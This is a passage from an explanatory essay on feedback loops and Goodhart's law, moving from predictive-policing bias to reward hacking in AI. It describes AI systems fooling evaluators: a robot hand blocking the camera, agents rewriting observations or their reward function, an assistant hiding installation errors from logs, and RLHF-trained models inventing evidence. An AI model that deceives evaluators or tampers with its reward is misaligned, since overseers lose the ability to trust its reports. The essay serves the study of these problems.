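These figures assume that reports accurately reflect crime. If the districts have equal crime but people in A report it twice as often, the same formula sends 67 per cent of patrols to A for any weight on reports above zero. Relying only on victims' reports therefore replaces one biased sample with another. In a simulation based on victimisation and reporting rates in Bogotá, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found that their models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, regardless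 of actual crime.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a policing algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm came from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to American police departments. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place. For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

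Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance that was already in the records, without any feedback.

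Lum and Isaac then simulated feedback. They added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then fed the enlarged records back into the algorithm. The gap between its predictions for targeted and untargeted places grew over the year. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in any real department.

Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events, and that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, not dealing. The feedback result also doesn't depend on where the users live. PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crime, and told Mic in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol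 amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that this was because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair defence of the product, but it concedes that drug records can be biased.

Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to the same Oakland data. The two districts with the most past incidents had 609 and 379, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. In simulations that used only patrols' discoveries and gradually dropped old records, it received virtually all patrols. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, their formula gives it about 60 per cent, which is still too high but much closer.

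### Los Angeles and Baltimore

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues analysed in 2018. On some days human analysts chose the hot spots, and on others an algorithm did. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders, who did the research, said the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same either way. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it is weak evidence about feedback, because the trial didn't measure how patrols would concentrate after long use and both methods could have relied on the same biased records.

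Evidence on longer use still comes mainly from simulation. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot methods, which map where recorded crimes are densest, in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They used recorded crimes in Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 2019. Each day an algorithm placed 40 or 400 officers, and an officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime in his neighbourhood. The next day's data included only the crimes officers detected and, in half of the settings, the 40 per cent of crimes that victims reported.

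Under PredPol, patrols became less evenly matched to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, including those with victim reports. The same happened in six settings with a hot-spot map based on the past month of records, and in three with a map based on a longer history. PredPol's patrols started out fairer and deteriorated faster, but over the 300 days they were still usually the fairest. PredPol also detected the most crime on average in seven settings.

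The direction of the racial bias depended on the records. PredPol shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when given only aggravated assaults, and mostly towards White ones when given all crimes. The urn model predicts this kind of result, since the feedback loop amplifies whatever difference the data contain. However, crime itself moved around the city during the 300 days of the simulation, so its effect is hard to separate from that of feedback. Semsar and colleagues also couldn't test the effect of unequal reporting, because they treated the police database as a full list of crimes and applied one reporting rate everywhere.

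### Correcting the sample

The council with the potholes corrected its figures by dividing each count by the chance that an inspector would see a hole. Statisticians have used this method, known as Horvitz–Thompson estimation, since 1952. A police force could apply it by weighting each discovery by 1/p, where p is the chance that a patrol was in that district on that day.

Ensign and colleagues propose a version that discards records instead of weighting them. If patrols go to A 60 per cent of the time, the police should expect more discoveries there, so they drop 60 per cent of A's discoveries from the training data and 40 per cent of B's. With a true crime rate of λ in both districts, a day's patrol adds 0.6 × 0.4 × λ records to A on average and 0.4 × 0.6 × λ to B. These equal additions eventually outweigh the original 6 and 4. Residents' reports don't depend on where patrols go, so they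 need no discount. When PredPol's inputs were filtered this way in simulation, its predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. But the method wastes a lot of data. If patrols split 90 to 10 between districts with equal crime, the police would discard 82 per cent of their discoveries.

Both methods require the planner to know the chance of observation, and that chance must be above zero. A district that no patrol visits has no records to reweight, just as a type of defendant whom no judge releases has no outcomes. Very small chances also cause trouble, because if a patrol visits a district one day in a hundred, a single lucky discovery there counts as a hundred. The correction covers only the selection that the planner knows about. If officers notice twice as much crime in A because the software has put them on alert, the corrected records will still show twice as much crime there. Ensign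 and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if discoveries and reports don't follow true crime rates.

A random audit gives each case a known chance of being observed. The police could set aside one patrol in ten, send it to a district chosen at random, and estimate crime rates only from those visits. Tax authorities do something similar when they examine a random sample of returns. The method works only for crimes that the auditors can detect, and a passing patrol can't detect fraud or violence at home. It also takes many visits. The police would need roughly 15,000 random visits to each district to distinguish reliably between crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, but only about 200 to detect a twofold difference.

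Random audits can also supply outcomes missing because of selective labels, if the planner is willing to approve some cases it would normally reject. A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants and accept the losses in exchange for the information. A court can hardly release a random sample of defendants to find out which are dangerous, so bail researchers have to rely on disagreements between judges.

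## Objectives that score what is seen

In the urn model, every officer was honest and nobody gained by changing the records. Now suppose a police commander earns a bonus when recorded burglaries fall. She can catch burglars, or she can tell her officers to log break-ins as lost property. Both reduce recorded burglaries, but only the first reduces actual burglaries, and the second is easier. In the earlier notation, relabeling break-ins raises M(d) by changing the records d directly, while the state s stays much the same.

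A planner can score well without doing its task whenever its objective scores observations and its actions affect what the evaluator sees. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that they were training with RLHF to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

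### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers the extreme case of this possibility. It defines a "delusion box" as any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program d. The action produces an observation e from the world, and the agent receives d(e). At first d returns e unchanged, but the agent can change d at any time.

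Consider an agent that maximises reward, where the reward is part of what it observes and lies between 0 and 1. Let P be its probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it can expect at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always pay full reward. The first amount is larger when

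P > 1/(2 − r̄)

So an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 may not use it until it is 91 per cent sure. As the agent explores, P can come arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent with any r̄ below 1 will eventually use the box.

Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about two other agents. One, whose goal is defined by its observations, can have the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The other, which tries to predict its next observation, can have the box produce a series that is trivial to predict. Only their fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself.

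They call these results "statements" with "arguments", not theorems with proofs, and the agents are idealised reasoners too powerful for any computer to run. They also consider environments that can alter the agent's code. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box already gets all the reward it can, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code. They argue that, in a simple case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

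### Scoring a model of the world

The agents that use the box all have objectives defined on observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, then computes its utility from the model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness, not his view of them. If he watches a film in the evening, he knows it is a film, so it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs.

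An agent like this would gain nothing from the box, because it would remember switching the box on and its model would predict that the world behind the box was no better than before. For this to work, the utility has to depend on the agent's past actions as well as its observations.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof. The proposal also creates a new problem for the designer, who has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer must describe the things he cares about well enough for the agent to find them in a model that doesn't exist yet. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

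Another approach, proposed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats reward as evidence about what is valuable. Its model has an unknown true utility function over states, an inner reward, and a "self-delusion function" that turns the inner reward into the reward the agent sees. If the agent has set its sensor to always read 1, this function returns 1 whatever the inner reward is. The reading then provides no evidence about the true utility, so an agent that understands this has no reason to tamper with the sensor.

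de Font Reaulx gives an everyday example of separating reward from value. Someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. No reward arrived in between, so the change must have come from inference. The difficulty for a machine is that it has to recognise when its sensor has stopped being informative, which it can only judge from other observations.

### One image from many possible worlds

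Scoring observations can go wrong even if the agent never tampers with its sensors. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagined a reward function that gave each camera image the rating a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. He argued that this still wouldn't be enough, because different states can produce the same image. A picture of people dying may be real or an excellent fake, and a black picture could mean almost anything. A reward based only on the current image gives all the states behind that image the same score, just as different traffic conditions can have the same average speed, and the agent can often choose which of those states to bring about.

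Whether such a reward works therefore depends, as with the hospital's infection count, on what the agent can do. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to gather the blue blocks in a room and rewards it for the amount of blue in its camera image. A robot with only a gripper may well gather the blocks, but one with a brush and blue paint can paint the wall in front of it instead.

The argument applies to rewards for a single observation or for the last few observations. It doesn't cover rewards for whole histories, such as the clips that people compare in RLHF, where an evaluator might notice the brush. It also doesn't apply if the agent can see the full state.

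Turner has since added a note saying that he no longer endorses the argument, because it treats a reward function as specifying a goal. He now thinks of reward as shaping a system during training. In the policy-gradient methods he has in mind, rewarding an action changes the network so that the computations behind that action are more likely to run again. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would develop computations about rubbish and bins. It might later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, yet have no tendency to press the button, because training has never reinforced doing so.

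Turner accepts that idealised reward-maximisers like Ring and Orseau's would behave as they describe. He also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Critics reply that training searches for policies that earn high reward, however those policies work internally. In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model first learned a series of easier ways to cheat and then had the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in well under 1 per cent of trials. This fits Turner's view, although the model had not been trained to rewrite its reward function.

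The disagreement is mostly about tricks that a system has never tried, such as using a delusion box. Once the robot hand had blocked the camera and an evaluator had approved, training made blocking more likely, whether or not the network represented approval as a goal.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the trained policy has access to the full state but the evaluator doesn't. Let s now stand for a whole sequence of states and G(s) for its return, meaning the total reward that the evaluator would assign if she knew everything. She sees only the sequence of observations that s produces, o = O(s). From it she forms a belief B(s | o), which gives the probability of each state sequence that could have produced what she saw. She then values the observations at their expected return:

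(B·G)(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two sequences, the difference between these expected returns determines how likely she is to prefer one to the other, by the usual RLHF formula. But the standard training procedure assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant, not G but

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

G_obs is how good s looks to her. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximizes the average G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average G, written J.

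Her beliefs may have been reasonable for the behaviour she was used to. If she knew exactly which policy had produced the observations and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. The problem arises when training changes the policy but she still interprets the observations the same way.

Two quantities describe her mistakes. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging them over a policy's behaviour gives two ways to compare the policy with a reference policy:

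- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. The evaluator underrates it less, but it has given up something of real value to achieve this.

Lang and colleagues count behavior as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the deception is intended. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has an hour a week with her supervisor. She spends the full hour reporting on last week's work, though fifteen minutes would be enough. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time to plan what comes next.

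Theorem 4.5 applies when observations are deterministic, meaning each state always produces the same observation. If one policy is best by J but not by J_obs, and another is best by J_obs but not by J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. The average E⁺ must therefore rise, or the average E⁻ must fall.

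### Hiding a failed installation

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. It first installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a package for running calculations on the graphics card), or try to install CUDA with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log.

Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 in total, a successful installation is worth 11 and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is the extra harm of hiding it. Hidden failure and stopping produce the same log, which mentions only the drivers. When the evaluator sees that log, she gives probability p_hide to a hidden failure and the rest to the possibility that the assistant never tried. She therefore values the log at

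p_hide × (−4 − r) + (1 − p_hide) × 1 = 1 − p_hide(5 + r)

The evaluator values a visible failure at −4. The assistant scores better by hiding failures than by showing them if she values a silent log above −4. This happens when p_hide, her probability that a silent log means a hidden failure, is less than 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, showing failures scores better only if p_hide is above about 83 per cent.

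The table gives each plan's average true and apparent returns for r = 1 in two settings. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and p_hide is 0.5. In the second, it succeeds one time in ten and the evaluator is very suspicious, with p_hide at 0.9.

| Plan | True, first setting | Apparent, first setting | True, second setting | Apparent, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
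| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best plan is to install openly, but hiding errors looks better to the evaluator, which leads to deceptive inflation. In the second, CUDA will probably fail to install, so the assistant ought to stop. But the evaluator takes a short log as a sign of a cover-up, so the plan that looks best to her is to attempt the installation anyway and let her watch it fail, which is called overjustification.

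When the chance of success is above zero and below one-third, no intermediate level of suspicion solves the problem. Stopping is then the best plan, but hiding errors always looks better to the evaluator. A failed attempt with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping, and a successful one produces a log that the evaluator likes much more.

In a second example, the assistant's task is to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. This time a successful installation is silent unless the assistant asks for a long, annoying log. Here p_default is the evaluator's probability that silence means a quiet success. If she is too trusting, the assistant does best by not installing NumPy. If she is too suspicious, it produces the long log to prove it did the work.

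### Modelling what the evaluator can see

Designers who know that the evaluator has only a partial view can take it into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in a small experiment. They fitted the reward function to the evaluator's choices using the correct B and compared the result with ordinary RLHF, keeping the penalty r at 1 throughout.

| Setting | Best plan | Ordinary RLHF | With the evaluator's view modelled |
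|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_hide = 0.5 | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.9 | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, p_default = 0.1 | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF missed the best plan in all four settings. RLHF that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck. The evaluator was synthetic, the training data contained her exact choice probabilities, and the experimenters knew her beliefs (B) because they had written them. Experimenters working with real people would have to estimate B, which differs from person to person.

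The CUDA example needed luck because the evaluator's choices don't contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. Suppose she considers the two cases equally likely when she sees that log. Adding 100 to the return for success with errors off and subtracting 100 from the return for success with errors on leaves her expected return for the log at 11, so all her choices stay the same. No amount of feedback can rule out these altered returns, but an assistant trained on them would always switch error messages off.

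Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity with two sets. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every return function whose expected value under the evaluator's beliefs is zero for every observation sequence, so adding one to G doesn't change her choices. The map Γ adds up the rewards along a sequence, and its image, written im Γ, contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. The overlap of the two sets is the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B. The feedback determines G, up to a constant, only if the overlap contains nothing but zero.

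In the NumPy example, the return can be inferred without ambiguity. A silent log could mean success or stopping, so her choices reveal only an average of the two returns. But comparisons between other logs fix the rewards of the states involved in stopping, which determine the return for stopping. The return for success then follows from the average. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed B cause only small errors in the inferred return. Designers need other information, such as an occasional full inspection of the machine, if ambiguity remains.

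### Evaluators misled in practice

The model assumes an idealised evaluator, so it can't show how often real people are fooled. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this in a 2024 study that gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. Some tasks were questions about long passages, and others were programming problems. RLHF made the language models better at convincing the evaluators but not much better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained models selected or invented evidence for their answers. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tried.

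Those models are old, and the time limit matters. An evaluator with an afternoon for each comparison would catch more errors, though few companies could afford that. The evaluators could in principle have found everything they needed in the passage or the code, so this failure is somewhat different from the missing log entries. Lang and colleagues still treat it as evidence for deceptive inflation, which seems reasonable, since the effect on training is the same whether the evaluator can't see an error or has no time to look for it.

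In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied shopping assistants whose customers rate the conversation before they find out whether the product suits them. An assistant trained on these ratings learns to be optimistic about features that the customer can't check. The researchers instead showed the evaluator a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. In an online study, people reached their goals more often with the assistant trained on these hindsight ratings, and were more satisfied with it. In the terms used above, hindsight lets the evaluator see more of the state sequence. It helps only with failures that appear within the simulated period, and the training feedback came from language models acting as customers.

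A later 2025 paper by Liang and others found that RLHF made such assistants much more likely to claim that a product had a desirable feature when they had no information about it. After training, these claims were also less closely connected to a separate measure of what the model treated as true. Training had apparently changed the model's claims more than the information it held. If so, the system already contains some of the information that evaluators lack.

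### The pointers problem

So far the evaluator's values have been clear, and she has only been unable to see whether the world satisfied them. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks there is a more basic difficulty, which is that people's values are mostly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Statisticians call such quantities latent variables. A person's eyes receive only light, and everything else is part of her model of the world. Yet she wants her friend to be happy, not just to look happy. She can even hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living well, although she will never find out.

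Wentworth gives the example of a system that learns people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. People notice it and rank the world low only if the pictures include a news report about mass graves, so the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

The obvious remedy is to make the system's objective depend on the genocide itself. That requires identifying which part of the system's model corresponds to what people mean by the word. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. If the system uses a person's model of the world, its predictions may be poor. If it uses a better model, some of the things she cares about may not exist in that model. For example, she may want ghosts to be happy, but the better model may not contain ghosts. Hibbard's designer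 had the same difficulty when he tried to describe what he valued before the agent had learned its model.

Several readers disagreed with Wentworth in the comments on his essay. One argued that an advanced AI will understand English very well, including what people would want their words to refer to, so the matching variables must be somewhere in its model. Wentworth agreed that they might exist but replied that designers still have to find them or attach a training signal to them. Suppose a system is trained to make someone press a button, and she promises to press it if the system designs a fusion generator for her. The system may understand exactly what she wants and still supply a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button.

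The same critic thought this conflated two problems. We could imagine an alien who, after a long conversation, understands human happiness as well as we do but doesn't care about it. Finding the concept and making a system act on it therefore seem to be separate tasks. Wentworth answered that specifying the concept precisely enough to train on is part of finding it, whatever the training method.

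A later commenter pointed out that language models already do what people mean when they ask for the butter. This objection has grown stronger as models have improved, and it makes Wentworth's worry less convincing for ordinary requests. But everybody at the table can see when a robot passes the wrong dish. The genocide example depends on something that nobody giving feedback can see, and doing well on tasks where people can see mistakes is weak evidence about that.

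Other readers doubted that people care about the truth behind their estimates. One suggested that he wants his friend to really be happy only because a pretence would eventually break down and hurt him. This may be true of some wishes, but it doesn't seem to fit Wentworth's example of someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. She would be upset to learn that the engravers had left it off, and she would want it there even if she were certain never to find out.

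People also disagreed about whose beliefs the system should use. One reader thought it should adopt the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, along with their values, since otherwise it might act on a theory they had good reason to distrust. He had met a lot of resistance to an earlier version of this idea from people who considered human beliefs too unreliable to use this way.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

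Evaluators could avoid some of these problems if they could get the system to report what its internal model represents. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this research problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and its owners choose plans whose predicted footage they like. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The footage looks fine, but the system's internal model may well represent the theft, because the system needed that information to predict the footage.

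The owners could train a second program, a "reporter", to read the internal model and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If they trained it on cases where they know the answer, two different reporters would do equally well. One translates what the internal model represents. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when the owners need the right one. If the footage fooled the owners into mislabelling a few training cases, the second reporter would even score higher than the first. The second reporter has the same fault as G_obs, since both return what the evaluator would believe.

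Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved, though experiments have had some success with easier versions. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recovered 89 per cent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in the classifiers' training data. In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it, then tested ways for an auditor to uncover it. One of the most effective was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

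In both experiments, the researchers planted the knowledge themselves, so they could check the results against it. The vault's owners have nothing to check against, and a method that recovers planted knowledge might still produce only what a person would have believed about the diamond.

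## How harder search widens the gap

An evaluator who badly overrates one answer in a thousand does little harm if she sees only a few ordinary answers. But if a planner compares ten thousand answers and delivers the one she would rate highest, it will probably deliver one of her mistakes. Searching widely is enough to cause this, even if nobody alters the records or hides anything from her.

### The best of a thousand options

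Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 options. Each has a true value U and a score M = U + X, where X is the error. U and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a correlation of 0.71 with true value, so it is a reasonable guide for ordinary options.

The scores have a variance of 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the share of a score that is real. When both means are zero, it is

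E(U | M = m) = m × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X))

When true value and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the winner's score on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error. High true value and lucky error both raise an option's score, so the winner typically has both.

The planner still gains a lot by searching, since an option picked at random is worth 0 on average. But it predicts that its chosen option is worth 4.6 when the true value is 2.3, and the best of the 1,000 options is worth 3.24.

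*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this disappointment in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of each project and managers pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the managers should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate. In the simplest case, three projects are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

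Disappointment shrinks as the projects become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, disappointment is 0.54 and the managers pick the best project 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, disappointment is 0.07 and they pick the best project 98 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the 0.54 figure in a *Correction to* their original paper, where they had printed 0.22.

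Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. In the example of 1,000 options, the planner would halve every score. It would then correctly expect 2.3, but it would choose the same option as before. Shrinking improves the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the first has an expected value of 3/5, or 0.6, and the second 2/1.25, or 1.6, so the planner should take the second. To shrink the scores correctly, the planner has to know how noisy each one is.

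*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and concludes that optimising for a measure, however weakly, makes a planner more likely to miss its target. That conclusion is too strong for the example above. Searching 10,000 options instead of 1,000 widens the gap between score and value from 2.3 to 2.7, but it also raises the winner's true value by the same amount.

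### Errors with heavier tails

That result depends on how rare large errors are. Replacing the normal error with one whose probability density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²) leaves the mean, the variance and the correlation between score and value unchanged, but an error above 5 then occurs about once in 600 options instead of once in 3.5 million. The figures below are averages, and those in the last column are approximate.

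| Options searched | Best true value available | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a planner that searches 10,000 options does worse than one that searches 10. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of about 1.5 under either kind of error. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5 with normal error. With the heavy-tailed error it is 0.4, because a score that high is more likely to come from a very large error than from a very large true value.

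Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the error is independent of true value, and its tail is heavy in a slightly stronger sense and sufficiently heavier than that of true value. Then, as the planner raises its minimum score, the average true value of the qualifying options approaches the average of all options, which the planner could have got by choosing at random. If the error is independent but its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the qualifying options grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal,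 score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Kwa and colleagues also consider the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on the trained policy for moving away from the original model. Engineers measure this distance by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much likelier an answer is under the new policy than under the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. If rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence by answering as before nearly all the time and very occasionally giving a wildly overrated answer. For example, a reward of a million on one answer in 100,000 raises the average by about 10, as much as a reward of 1,000 on one answer in a hundred, but with less departure from the original model.

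Two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, showed little sign of heavy tails. Their rewards for tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts looked roughly normally distributed in most tests. A direct search for high-scoring strings found no enormous rewards, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out such rewards.

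Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, true value is standard normal. The error is normal with a variance of 4 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all the others, so the metric is unbiased at every level of true value. Options that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre options with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for very high scores. The working suggests 1, since such scores favour the best of the mediocre options, but either way the planner never gets anything outstanding.)

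### Four effects under one name

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the effects attributed to Goodhart's law into four kinds. One is the regressional effect, in which selecting for a proxy selects for noise as well as value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably better than the average one, but some shorter candidate is probably better still. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest of the four to deal with, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimate of expected value.

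In the extremal effect, the search reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. Near the ground, for example, wind speed increases with height. An engineer who fitted a formula to readings from masts and used it to find the windiest altitude would choose the highest one available. But the relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air that the ground slows, so her formula no longer applies there. More readings from the masts, or more accurate ones, wouldn't have helped. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation similarly pushes language models towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data.

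The causal effect arises when the planner's own action breaks the relationship it relies on. Suppose a company measures the wind on a hillside correctly and then covers the hillside with windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so each produces less power than the readings implied. The company understood how wind relates to power, and none of its readings were extreme. The drugs in the heart trial also failed causally, because suppressing extra beats didn't give patients the benefit that having fewer extra beats had seemed to give.

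Manheim and Garrabrant call the last kind adversarial. The planner sets a metric for other people, who have their own goals and whose responses can cause any of the other three effects. This can happen without hostility, for example when people just want to keep their jobs.

### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the British government set targets for waiting times in the English health service, published hospital ratings, and put managers' jobs at risk if their hospitals failed. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The National Audit Office reported in 2004 that 23 per cent of patients had stayed longer in 2002, and only 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

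Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined how staff met such targets in "What's Measured Is What Matters" (2006). Some patients waited in ambulances outside the emergency department until the hospital was confident it could treat them within four hours of entering. When the government measured performance over a single week, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" their response times. The audit office had earlier found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists for operations, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

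Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A consultant told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result.

These cases show that gaming happened, but not how much of the improvement it explains. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) looked for several of the predicted harms in data on the four-hour target and found no evidence of them. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) compared the actual distribution of waits with an estimate of what it would have been without the target. They concluded that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to admit more patients and order more treatment, which raised costs, but mortality among the affected patients fell by 14 per cent, probably because they were treated sooner.

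The four-hour target may have saved lives even though staff manipulated it. A government that judged progress only by the reported figures would have overestimated the improvement in some hospitals, but setting the target would not necessarily have been a mistake.

### Overoptimisation curves

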